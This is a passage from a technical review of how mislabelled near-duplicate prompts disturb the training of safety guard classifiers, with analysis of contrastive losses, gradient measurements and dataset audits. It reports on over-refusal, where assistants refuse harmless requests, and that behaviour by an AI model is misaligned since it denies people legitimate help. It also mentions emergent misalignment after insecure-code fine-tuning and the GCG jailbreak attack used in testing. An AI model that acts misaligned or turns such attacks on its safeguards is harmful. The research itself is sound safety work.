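The same fading appears in applied work. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) notes that the gradient of a cosine loss vanishes where many near-duplicate pairs lie. *DSFNet* (2024), which describes a system for ranking driving routes, reports that the push from negatives faded when training used cosines. The system's designers switched to a loss based on the angle itself, whose gradient does not depend on how close the vectors are. With that loss, a mislabelled near-copy would be pushed away at full strength. Unscaled inner products avoid the vanishing gradient in a different way, because training can then change a vector's length as well as its direction, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains. For two nearly parallel vectors, it would mostly change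 the length.

The analysis so far treats the two embeddings as points that can move independently, but one encoder produces both, which weakens the push further. If d is the distance between two unit vectors, their cosine is 1 − d²/2. A small change to the encoder's parameters therefore changes the cosine by −d times the change in d. For close texts, d is already small, and the change in d is small too because the embeddings of texts that activate nearly the same features move together.

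To separate two such close texts, the encoder has to turn small differences between texts into large differences between embeddings. Moving a pair from a cosine of 0.95 to 0.10 means increasing the distance between the embeddings from 0.32 to 1.34, a factor of 4.2. Starting from a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 9.5. A developer wants this for the lockout prompt, but for the paraphrase the encoder amplifies an incidental difference in wording, and it then amplifies the same difference in prompts unrelated to burglary.

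Pushing differently labelled texts too far apart can be harmful even when every label is right. *CoSENT* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trained a sentence encoder with a loss that pushes negative pairs apart until their cosine similarity falls to a chosen level. One of its datasets, PAWS, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, labelled by people according to whether the two sentences mean the same thing. On PAWS, the rank correlation between the encoder's similarities and the human labels was 0.07 when the loss pushed negatives towards −1, and 0.75 when it stopped pushing at 0.9. On a dataset with a wider range of sentence pairs, the difference was much smaller, 0.66 against 0.71.

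A developer who keeps contrast pairs should therefore also check how far apart the loss pushes them. The guard's boundary has to separate the lockout prompt from the burglary prompt, but the two can stay fairly close because both are about getting into a locked house.

### CoSENT: ranking pairs by similarity

Huang and colleagues concluded that labels say too little about how similar two texts should be, and they proposed a loss that uses only the order of similarities. Qiu and Li trained their jailbreak detector with this loss, called CoSENT, counting same-label pairs as positive and harmful–benign pairs as negative. For a batch of such pairs, the loss is

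L = ln(1 + Σ e^(λ(s_n − s_p)))

The sum runs over every combination of a negative pair, with similarity s_n, and a positive pair, with similarity s_p. A term is large when the negative pair is more similar than the positive pair. The *Losses* page in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, a software library that includes CoSENT, describes λ as an inverse temperature with a default of 20, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.05.

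Qiu and Li trained with batches of eight. Suppose a batch contains four positive pairs with a similarity of 0.60 and four negative pairs with a similarity of 0.10. The loss is 0.0007, so the model learns almost nothing from the batch. Replacing one negative pair with the burglary prompt and its mislabelled paraphrase, which have a similarity of 0.95, raises the loss to 8.39, and that pair accounts for more than 99.9% of the sum. The factor √(1 − s²) still reduces the push on each embedding, but no other pair in the batch has a comparable influence.

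CoSENT, however, requires less separation between the two texts. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which describes an encoder for radiology reports, notes that the loss preserves the ranking of pairs and does not require any particular cosine. In the example, the loss drops to 0.07 once the paraphrase pair's cosine falls from 0.95 to 0.40, with the positive pairs still at 0.60, so the encoder doesn't have to make the two texts look unrelated. The ranking must still be right. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* warns that CoSENT passes on the noise when its labels come from a crude source, and a mislabelled paraphrase gives it a backwards ranking to learn.

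### How often two close texts meet

These calculations assume that both texts are in the same batch, which is rare in ordinary contrastive training. If 100,000 examples are shuffled into batches of 256, the paraphrase has a 255 in 99,999 chance of sharing a batch with the burglary prompt in any given epoch (pass through the training set). That is about once every 390 epochs. Few training runs last that long, so most individual pairs never share a batch.

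Larger batches can raise that rate. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images, which in a set of 100,000 would bring a given pair together in about 6% of epochs. Clusters of paraphrases can also make conflicts more frequent, because every version labeled unsafe conflicts with every version labeled safe. If a language model has rewritten the burglary prompt thirty times, and twenty versions are labeled unsafe and ten safe, there are 200 conflicting pairs. With batches of 256, one of those pairs should appear in the same batch about every second epoch.

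Hard-negative mining raises the rate far more, because it deliberately selects close examples with different labels. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, define a rule that draws negatives whose label differs from the anchor's and favours those with nearby embeddings. In one version, the chance of drawing a negative is proportional to e^(βs/τ), where s is its similarity to the anchor, τ is the temperature, and β sets how strongly the rule favours close negatives. Suppose 50,000 examples are labelled safe, and the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95 to the burglary prompt while the rest have a similarity of 0.10. Uniform sampling picks the paraphrase once in 50,000 draws on average. With β = 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the mining rule picks it in 9% of draws.

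In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on image datasets, this sampling produced better classifiers than ordinary supervised contrastive learning. But their analysis assumes every label is correct. A developer who mines a pooled safety dataset this way will collect labelling errors along with the useful contrast pairs.

Some losses in the Sentence Transformers library apply a milder form of mining within each batch. One keeps only the most distant positive and the closest negative for each anchor. If the burglary prompt and the paraphrase happen to be in the same batch, it ignores the other negatives, but it does nothing to put them there. Another uses only "semi-hard" negatives, which are slightly farther from the anchor than the positive. If the positive's similarity to the anchor is 0.60, this loss would skip the paraphrase at 0.95. It would also skip a lockout prompt at 0.95, so the guard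 would learn nothing from that comparison.

CoSENT compares similarities between pairs, so it pushes two texts in the same batch apart only if the developer has paired them. Qiu and Li trained on about 16,000 pairs built from 7,919 WildGuardMix prompts. That many prompts allow roughly 15.6 million harmful–benign pairs, so if half of the 16,000 were harmful–benign pairs chosen at random, any given one had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included. These low odds may help explain why training worked so well despite the dataset's disputed labels. A developer who instead paired each harmful prompt with its closest benign neighbour would include nearly all the close pairs with conflicting labels, and would train on each one in every epoch.

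A wrong label can still do harm when the two prompts rarely share a batch. With cross-entropy they never need to share one, because both prompts update the same classifier whenever they appear. In contrastive training, the paraphrase also serves as an anchor in every epoch, whether or not the burglary prompt is in the batch. Its label makes the safe prompts its positives and the unsafe prompts its negatives, although its embedding starts among the unsafe ones. In a balanced two-label batch of 256, if its similarity is 0.60 to the unsafe prompts and 0.10 to the safe ones, its loss is 9.86. A correctly labelled anchor with similarity 0.60 to its positives and 0.10 to its negatives has a loss of 4.85.

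For a guard trained with two labels and ordinary shuffling, the wrong label probably matters more than the collision between the two near-duplicates. Deleting the burglary prompt would prevent the collision, but the paraphrase would stay in the training data and still pull towards the safe class, whereas correcting the paraphrase's label fixes both problems.

### What "destabilise" can mean

The claim that cross-label near-duplicates destabilise contrastive training could refer to several effects. Divergence, in which the loss grows without limit, is the least likely. The shares in the supervised contrastive gradient add up to 1, so the gradient's length before scaling cannot exceed 2/τ, whatever the labels are. Khosla and colleagues found that extremely low temperatures made training numerically unstable, but they used a standard image dataset with no conflicting duplicates added.

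Identical texts with different labels set a floor on the loss, for contrastive losses as well as cross-entropy. If an anchor has a single positive and an identical text among its negatives, its loss cannot fall below ln 2, the same floor as for cross-entropy. For CoSENT, a negative pair of identical texts in a batch with four positive pairs sets a floor of ln 5, or 1.61. These floors are low when averaged over a dataset. If 1% of the examples belonged to identical pairs with opposite labels, the average cross-entropy could not fall below 0.007. A developer might never notice this, and the floor alone does not make the guard worse on other prompts.

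Gradient variance is closer to what people usually mean by instability. At p = 0.5, the burglary prompt and an identical text with the opposite label still have gradients of −0.5h and 0.5h. When the two land in different batches, the weights move one way and then back, and this continues until the learning rate falls. The effect is easier to see with some losses than with others. If putting both texts in the same batch of 256 raises the supervised contrastive loss by 3.35 for each of the two anchors, the batch average rises by only 0.03. With CoSENT and a batch of eight pairs, one such pair dominates the whole update.

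The effect on neighbouring embeddings could be more serious, and the loss curve might not show it. As an anchor, the paraphrase pulls safe prompts towards a region full of burglary requests and pushes unsafe ones out of it. In a rough analogue, Qiu and Li trained an encoder to separate harmful from benign prompts, then continued training with a second objective that also pushed different clusters of harmful prompts apart. Over five rounds, the harmful–benign silhouette score on WildGuardMix, which measures how well separated the two groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.2% for their detector based on typical embeddings, and from 94.4% to 92.8% for a linear classifier. A clustering program determined which prompts were pushed apart, and the whole harmful class was affected, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of a few wrong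 labels. The results do show that pushing apart texts that belong together can reduce accuracy, and that a classifier trained afterwards recovers part of the lost accuracy.

A large enough encoder can instead memorise the pair by learning that "holiday" means safe, which fits both labels and brings the loss close to zero. The loss curve looks healthy, and the damage appears only when someone rewords the request. Losses that tolerate wrong labels are designed to limit this by reducing the weight of examples whose labels the model assigns a low probability. A developer can test for memorisation by writing new versions of both prompts. A guard that has learned from the lockout prompt that the owner matters should also allow "I'm locked out of my flat, how do I get in?", while one that has memorised the paraphrase may allow any burglary request that mentions a holiday.

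## Measured gradients: whether texts of similar meaning move a model in similar directions

With a frozen encoder, the embeddings and prediction errors of two texts determine whether their gradients conflict. Training most guard models also updates the encoder, or adapters inside it. The gradients then depend on how the whole network responds to each text, so they have to be measured.

### Documents and their translations

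Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 educational web pages, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had about 5% of their characters replaced, about 5% of their words dropped, or every other letter capitalised. They computed the gradient of a language model's next-word loss with respect to all its parameters for each version, and measured its cosine similarity to the original page's gradient. As a baseline, they compared the gradients of unrelated English pages.

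In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered page were no closer to those of the original pages than the gradients of unrelated English pages were, and some were further away. The gradients mostly reflected language and capitalisation, so a French translation could move the model in a direction less similar to the original's than an English page on another subject would. In more capable models, the gradients of altered pages were consistently closer to those of the originals than the gradients of unrelated pages were.

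Kazdan and colleagues published the cosines as plots. They also report an AUC, the measure Frias used for encoders. Here it measures how often the original page's gradient is closer to an altered page's gradient than to an unrelated page's. The AUC stays near 0.5 early in training and rises later. Larger models in the same family reach a given AUC in fewer steps.

They therefore define duplicates by their effect on a model. Two texts are effective duplicates if the cosine between their gradients is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Two prompts could be effective duplicates for a large guard model but not for a small one.

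Their theory splits each gradient into a part common to all texts, a part common to all wordings of one meaning, and a part specific to the wording. Let ρ be the meaning part's share of the squared length that remains after the part common to all texts is removed. If the wording parts are independent, the gradients of two wordings of one meaning have an expected cosine of about ρ, and n such wordings count as n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent examples. Thirty rewrites of the burglary prompt would count as 7.7 examples at ρ = 0.1, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.1 at ρ = 0.9.

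As a collection grows, semantic duplicates also become common faster than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages and measured each page's distance to its nearest neighbour. This distance shrank predictably in samples of up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond 10 million. The change came at about a tenth of that size in a collection of 44 million machine-written documents. A developer who counts near-duplicates in 10,000 synthetic safety prompts and extrapolates to several million may therefore underestimate their number.

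The researchers tested the effects of duplication with exact repeats because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on pages drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. Small pools barely affected the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. That harm comes from learning the same thing too often, which is a different problem from learning contradictory things.

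### From aligned gradients to opposed ones

None of these pages had a safety label, so the study cannot show directly what happens when two duplicates have different labels. Inferring from aligned gradients that different labels would produce opposed ones is only partly a matter of arithmetic.

The arithmetic half generalises the formula for a frozen encoder. If ∇z is the gradient of the guard's score for "unsafe", before that score becomes the probability p, the inner product of the two loss gradients is

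(p − y)(p′ − y′) k, where k = ∇z·∇z′

With a frozen encoder, k is h·h′. If k is positive, changing one of two matching labels turns aligned gradients into opposed ones.

Suppose a guard gives the burglary prompt and its paraphrase p = 0.7 each, and k is 0.9 times the burglary prompt's inner product with itself. A step on the burglary prompt, labelled unsafe, raises its score by 0.3, in units of that inner product times the learning rate. A step on the paraphrase, labelled safe, lowers the burglary prompt's score by 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 in the same units. After both steps, the guard is less likely to flag the burglary prompt than before. The wrong label has the larger effect because the guard already rated both prompts as probably unsafe.

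The other half is whether k is large for real paraphrases, which is an empirical question. Kazdan and colleagues compared gradients for predicting a page's own words, which differ between a page and its translation. A guard trained to output only a label predicts the same word for a page and its translation, so its gradients could align more closely than the ones they measured. But none of their six alterations was an ordinary paraphrase in the same language, which is the case that matters most here.

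### Sentence pairs with little correlation

Results for short sentences look less favourable. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) took 500 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, in which people have graded how similar the two sentences are. They used Llama 2 7B with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Across the pairs, they found little correlation between the cosine similarity of the embeddings and that of the adapter's gradients.

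They argue that two similar inputs may even produce opposing gradients. A weak correlation doesn't establish this, because the cosines between gradients could vary widely and still all be positive.

The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether a text's gradient is closer to its duplicate's than to an unrelated text's. The other study's correlation tests whether finer differences in meaning predict finer differences in gradient, which could be false even if duplicates have similar gradients. The texts also differ in length. One changed word can account for much of the gradient of a ten-word sentence, while a gradient averaged over 2,000 tokens depends much less on any one token. Finally, one study computed gradients for all the model's parameters, and the other only for an adapter's.

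The model could also matter, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and gradients align better in more capable models. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same texts in the same model, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes, but the measure and the length of the texts seem the most likely explanations. Safety prompts are usually short, so the weak correlation suggests that two prompts with similar embeddings may not have similar gradients.

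Sridharan and colleagues' training experiment suggests that embeddings still carry useful information about gradients. They split a training set into clusters, trained a separate adapter on each, and used a small router to choose an adapter for each question. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B, in per cent:

| Training data | One adapter for everything | Random clusters | Embedding clusters | Gradient clusters |
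|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, stories, code and mathematics | 48.1 | 38.3 | 53.3 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.6 | 35.4 | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.4 | 24.3 | 32.9 | 46.8 |

Embedding clusters beat random ones by 9 to 18 points. Part of that gap may come from the router, which cannot learn to predict a random assignment. But embedding clusters also beat a single adapter on all three sets, so grouping texts by meaning did group examples that train well together. Gradient clusters beat embedding clusters by under 2 points on GSM8K and by 14 on MATH.

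### Filtering by gradient

If gradients contain information that embeddings lack, a developer could prune by gradient instead. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) do this for assistant fine-tuning data in *Follow the Gradient*, and one of their preliminary tests is relevant to contrast pairs.

That test used emergent misalignment, a known side effect of fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one with probability 0.865 in a Mistral model and 0.604 in a Qwen model.

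Gradients can therefore separate texts that look much alike, as a developer would want for the burglary and lockout prompts. How well they do so varies greatly between models, and the Qwen figure is not far above guessing. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so the gradients of a guard model that hasn't yet learned a distinction might separate the texts less well.

To filter Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all 939,343 examples and removed the 20% whose gradients aligned best with a set of unsafe responses. They tested the resulting models with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. Training on the remaining examples cut the attack's success rate by up to 22% relative to training on the full set. The gradient filter also outperformed one that used a language model to judge the examples. Much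 of what the gradient filter removed looked harmless, including failed attempts to use tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks.

Pruning helped here, but the filter chose examples by the direction in which they push the model, not by their resemblance to other examples, so the result is weak evidence for deleting near-duplicates. A developer could adapt the method to search a safety set for prompts whose gradients conflict. Early in training, that search would return both the lockout prompt and the mislabelled paraphrase, so someone would still have to read the results.

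A gradient also describes only one small training step, and training takes thousands. While tuning their method on mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity to the training set predicted which test questions a model would start getting right after training. With the settings they chose, the AUC was 0.684, which is well above chance (0.5) but far from reliable.

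### How training on one prompt changes another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the measurement closest to a guard's task in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They study over-refusal, in which an assistant refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", where "python" is a programming language. They call such prompts seemingly toxic and genuinely harmful ones toxic. Their models are assistants, but the first word of a reply largely determines whether the assistant refuses, so it works much like a guard's label.

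They work out how a training step on a prompt x changes the answer to another prompt x′:

1. The model gives every possible first word a score. Let J(x) hold the gradients of those scores with respect to the parameters, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores.
2. A training step on x with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηJ(x)ᵀG.
3. To a first approximation, that changes the scores for x′ by −ηJ(x′)J(x)ᵀG.
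4. The softmax function turns the new scores into new probabilities.

The product K(x′, x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a guard that outputs a single score, K is the number k from the earlier formula.

In a language model, K has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, so it is too large to compute in full. Lu and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring words and a subset of the parameters, such as the last few layers. They shift those parameters slightly along the gradient of one score for x, first forwards and then backwards, and record how the scores for x′ change. They take the square root of the sum of the squared entries in this reduced matrix and divide it by the same quantity for x′ paired with itself.

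The result, which can be called the coupling of the two prompts, is never negative. It measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the other. The direction of the effect depends on the answer being taught, through G.

Lu and colleagues measured the coupling between the effects of training on different prompts, using 25 toxic and 25 seemingly toxic but harmless prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The coupling between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high before safety training and hardly changed during it. Each step that taught the model to refuse a toxic prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the seemingly toxic ones. In one example, the chance of refusing a question about cutting jobs at a company rose and fell with the chance of refusing one about "terminating" disliked people.

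Every label in that experiment was correct, so strong coupling can do harm even without labelling errors. Training on a mislabelled paraphrase would also teach the model the wrong answer for the original through the same coupling.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

The proposed remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a short contrastive stage before ordinary safety training. It uses the 250 seemingly toxic prompts in XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Prompts from the same group form positive pairs, and prompts from different groups form negative pairs. The loss is applied to the embeddings at a middle layer, and later layers stay frozen.

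The loss, called circle loss, ignores negative pairs whose cosine similarity s is already below 0.25, so it stops pushing the two groups apart well before they point in opposite directions. Above that threshold, each pair contributes e^(16(s − 0.25)²), which is about 7 at a similarity of 0.60 and 2,540 at 0.95. The closest pairs therefore dominate, as they do in other contrastive losses. This stage takes less than a minute and is followed by the usual safety training, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 other toxic prompts paired with refusals.

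After the contrastive stage, the coupling between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially, while the other couplings changed only slightly. Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that making the embeddings less similar must reduce the coupling, but the proof has a gap. They show that one quantity and the embedding similarity are both at most a certain average, then conclude that the quantity is at most the similarity, which does not follow. The evidence for the claim is therefore the measured drop, in a sample of 75 prompts.

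They compared DCR with safety training alone, safety training plus the seemingly toxic XSTest prompts, and two methods, Surgical and SCANS, that adjust the model's internal activations to change how readily it refuses. In the table below, "answered" is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, averaged over four benchmarks other than XSTest. "Safe" is the percentage of responses to 938 toxic prompts that a guard model judged safe.

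| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B: answered | Safe | Qwen2.5-7B: answered | Safe | Llama-3-8B: answered | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training alone | 78 | 72 | 72 | 95 | 82 | 93 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 78 | 77 | 78 | 95 | 82 | 91 |
| Surgical | 68 | 78 | 88 | 93 | 79 | 91 |
| SCANS | 88 | 65 | 83 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| DCR | 88 | 81 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 91 |

With DCR, models answered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than with safety training alone. Safety improved by 9 points on the smallest model and fell by 1 or 2 on the others. On the smallest model, SCANS answered as many harmless prompts as DCR but was much less safe. Surgical matched DCR on Qwen2.5-7B, but its answers were worse. A language model rated them above the answers from safety training alone in 36% of comparisons, compared with 46% for DCR.

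DCR also has drawbacks. Its answers won about 46% of those comparisons on both larger models, where 50% would be a tie. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell by 2 to 6 points. More separation can also lower the win rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, increasing the passes over the contrastive data from three to five made the model answer more harmless prompts on at least four of the five benchmarks, but its win rate fell from 52% to 44%.

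The paper gives two figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the OR-Bench benchmark under the same settings, 83% in the main results and 93% in two follow-up tests. The table uses 83%, which is closer to the 80% that each of two other judges gave. Using 93% would raise the average from 88% to 91%.

### Whether XSTest weakens the result

DCR's scores on XSTest are inflated because the contrastive stage trained on the same 250 prompts. DCR raised the share of these prompts answered from 73% to 98%, from 66% to 93% and from 79% to 93% on the three models. Lu and colleagues call this an in-distribution test, and it provides little evidence about new prompts, so the table omits XSTest. The gains on the other benchmarks are smaller but still large.

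Seeing the XSTest prompts in training doesn't explain the gains either. The three models that saw them during ordinary safety training answered only 75%, 74% and 84% of them, and only one of the three improved on the other benchmarks. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since those models saw the prompts mixed in with about 21,000 other examples, and DCR also had 500 extra toxic prompts. Lu and colleagues also don't report checking whether the other benchmarks contain paraphrases of XSTest prompts.

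The scoring method seems a smaller concern. The main results count an answer as a refusal if it contains certain phrases. When GPT-5.1 judged the smallest model's answers instead, DCR averaged 90% over the four other benchmarks, compared with 74% for safety training alone.

Lu and colleagues have good evidence that DCR reduces over-refusal on new prompts, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing coupling. They measured the drop in coupling on XSTest prompts, and the contrastive stage had trained on all the seemingly toxic prompts in that set. They did not measure coupling on new seemingly toxic prompts.

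The two training groups also came from different sources, so the model could have learned to separate XSTest's style from HH-RLHF's without learning anything about harm. If so, it should have refused only prompts in the style of HH-RLHF, and its safety on other benchmarks should have dropped. Safety barely dropped, which suggests that the model learned at least something about harm. But the toxic prompts were a random sample, not counterparts of the harmless ones, so the experiment shows the benefit of separating two groups and does not isolate the effect of matched pairs like burglary and lockout.

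DCR keeps the prompts that a similarity-based pruning rule might delete. Safety training alone roughly shows what such pruning would leave, since its 1,000 toxic prompts come without deliberately chosen harmless lookalikes. The base models already had the coupling, so removing the lookalikes from the training data would not have removed it. However, DCR relies on correct labels, and people had checked XSTest's by hand. If the mislabelled paraphrase were in the seemingly toxic group, the contrastive stage would push it away from the burglary prompt, and later training on refusals would be less likely to correct the error.

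## Dataset audits: how often similar safety examples carry different labels

XSTest is small enough for people to check every label. A guard model's training set can be thousands of times larger, so auditors have to check a sample or automate the search. Some early audits of this kind examined abusive social-media posts.

### Early audits of abuse datasets

In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) audited three Twitter datasets, WZ, DT and FOUNTA. They trained five classifiers on each dataset and called a tweet contentious if at least three misclassified it. For every contentious tweet, they found the most similar tweet in the dataset and compared the two labels. They measured similarity by the cosine between tf-idf vectors, which represent a text by its word counts and give rare words more weight.

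They published the results as a grid of label combinations for each dataset. Adding up the cells gives these totals:

| Dataset | Tweets | Contentious tweets | Nearest tweet has another label | One label harmful, the other harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WZ | 13,202 | 1,928 | 1,032 | 1,009 |
| DT | 24,783 | 1,777 | 1,288 | 444 |
| FOUNTA | 99,999 | 12,799 | 10,233 | 4,145 |

The last column counts racism, sexism, hate and offensive or abusive language as harmful, and everything else, including spam, as harmless. In DT, about two thirds of the mismatches were between "hate" and "offensive", a distinction that a guard with two labels doesn't make.

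These totals are a poor estimate of how many duplicates have conflicting labels. They can include pairs that are not duplicates, because the search always returned the nearest tweet, however different it was. Classifiers also tend to get a tweet wrong when similar tweets have another label, so choosing tweets that classifiers got wrong favours mismatches. The totals can also miss conflicts, because Awal and colleagues did not look up the neighbours of tweets that most classifiers got right. And tf-idf, which also depends on shared words, would never match the burglary prompt with its paraphrase.

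The evidence from retweets is firmer because the texts are identical, so they are not contrast pairs. More than 10% of the tweets in FOUNTA are retweets, and most of those have inconsistent labels. For example, two copies of a self-deprecating joke are labelled "normal" and "abusive". Awal and colleagues suspect that different annotators labelled the copies.

A single annotator can also give similar texts different labels. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts each from the HateXplain, SBIC and Jigsaw online-comment datasets. They noticed such cases without using a similarity measure. They then tested their own consistency by labelling the SBIC texts twice, at least a week apart. Two of the five annotators gave each text one label, and on average they repeated 91% of their first labels. The other three gave each text three labels under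 different rules, and repeated 86% to 89% of them. The figures are rough because only five people took part, but they suggest that even one attentive person labelling a whole dataset would give identical texts different labels about one time in ten.

### HateXplain and a merger of 36 datasets

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) re-examined HateXplain, whose posts are labelled "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech", in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Their classifier disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 labels in the test set. Two researchers reviewed those cases and judged 335 of the labels problematic (17% of the test set). Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about an identity group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. Eilertsen and colleagues accept that some of the 335 may be legitimate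 disagreements. The review covered only labels the classifier disagreed with, so it would have missed any wrong label that the classifier reproduced.

Leaving out the 335 cases raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, but this is weak evidence that their labels were wrong. The classifier had missed all 335, and dropping any 335 of its 597 misses would have had the same effect. It got 1,325 labels right, which is 69% of the original 1,922 and 83% of the remaining 1,587. The published accuracies differ slightly because they are averages over five training runs.

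That review did not compare similar texts. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) checked only for identical texts when they merged 36 English hate-speech datasets, including HateXplain and FOUNTA. They removed 25,147 examples, or 3.73% of the total. If two copies in the same dataset had different labels, they deleted both. If a text was labeled harmful in one dataset and not harmful in another, they kept the harmful label. This last rule affected only 75 of about 650,000 examples.

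The count of 75 is reassuring only about exact copies, since Edman and colleagues describe no search for paraphrases. It also excludes conflicts within a single dataset, which were common in ToxiCR, a collection of code-review comments. If people label even identical texts differently about one time in ten, the count is probably low because the 36 datasets rarely share the same text word for word.

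### Finding wrong labels from nearest neighbours

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched 11 datasets for texts whose labels disagreed with those of texts similar in meaning. They compared meanings using embeddings from a general-purpose sentence encoder. Seven of the datasets used Jigsaw's comments, with each dataset labeled for a different kind of toxicity. The other four consisted of conversations with AI assistants: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, and Anthropic's Harmless and Red-Team.

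The method assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label. Suppose a share u of the texts is truly unsafe, an unsafe text has a chance a of being labelled safe, and a safe text has a chance b of being labelled unsafe. If the errors are independent, then

- a text is labelled unsafe with probability u(1 − a) + (1 − u)b;
- a text and its nearest neighbour are both labelled unsafe with probability u(1 − a)² + (1 − u)b²;
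- a text and both its neighbours are all labelled unsafe with probability u(1 − a)³ + (1 − u)b³.

The program counts how often each case occurs in the data and solves for u, a and b. For example, if half the texts are unsafe and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the three probabilities are 50%, 41% and 36.5%. In that dataset, 18% of texts would have a different label from their nearest neighbour, nearly twice the error rate, because a mistake in either text creates a mismatch.

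This gives the number of wrong labels but doesn't identify them. To find them, the program takes a vote among the labels of each text's nearest neighbours. Within each class, it ranks the texts by how strongly the vote supports their current label and flags those with the least support. The estimated error rates determine how many it flags.

The method flagged 2.2% to 5.7% of labels in the seven comment datasets, 4.5% in SafeRLHF, 7.0% in BeaverTails, 12.4% in Red-Team and 15.1% in Harmless. The mean across the 11 datasets was 6.16%.

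The way Zhu and colleagues prepared the data helps explain the two highest figures. Each item in Harmless is a pair of conversations, with a human judgement of which one is less harmful. They split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation harmless and the other harmful, even when both were harmful. Most of these pairs differ only in the assistant's last reply, so the split created thousands of near-duplicates with different labels. When they kept the pairs together and used the label only to record which conversation was worse, the method flagged 5.4%. For Red-Team, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange labelled harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

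To check the method, people relabelled 1,000 flagged comments from the general toxicity dataset and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments and 189 among the unflagged ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method catches 69% of errors (415 of 604), but that figure holds only for this sample, in which half the comments were flagged. In the full dataset only 4.82% were flagged, so flagged errors make up 0.0482 × 0.415 = 2.0% of all comments, and unflagged errors 0.9518 × 0.189 = 18.0%. The method would therefore catch about one error in ten, and more than half of its corrections would be wrong.

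In a second, more favourable check, an annotator who had read ChatGPT's explanations judged 91% of the toxicity labels correct before cleaning and 95% after. For BeaverTails, the figure rose from 89% to 96%. But each sample had only 200 texts, so the toxicity sample would have contained about ten flagged comments. The estimated error rate for the original toxicity labels also differed greatly between the two checks, at 20% and 9%, so it depends heavily on who does the checking.

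Contrast pairs break the method's main assumption. If the lockout prompt's nearest neighbours are burglary requests, their labels will outvote its correct one. In BeaverTails, Zhu and colleagues list as a correction a conversation about the best tool for picking a lock, which the method changed from safe to unsafe. That change may be wrong, since a locksmith could have the same conversation. HaloGuard's deliberately written benign twins would be at the same risk of being relabelled.

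### Datasets used to train guards

Of the four best-known guard datasets, only BeaverTails has an audit described here that compared neighbouring texts. The evidence for WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat comes from relabelling or from several people labelling the same text.

Ferrao and colleagues relabelled only hard prompts from WildGuardMix. Mo and colleagues sampled between 4,425 and 9,219 examples from each of the four datasets and asked people to settle the cases on which their three language models disagreed. Over a third of the unsafe examples in the finished benchmark belong to several categories of harm, so many of those disagreements may have been about the category rather than whether the example was safe.

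Some Aegis 2.0 prompts have labels from several annotators. For training, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses the majority label and treats a tie as unsafe. Like the rule that Edman and colleagues used, this tie-break removes the contradiction by always choosing the stricter label, so a guard trained on the result learns to flag prompts that half the annotators considered safe.

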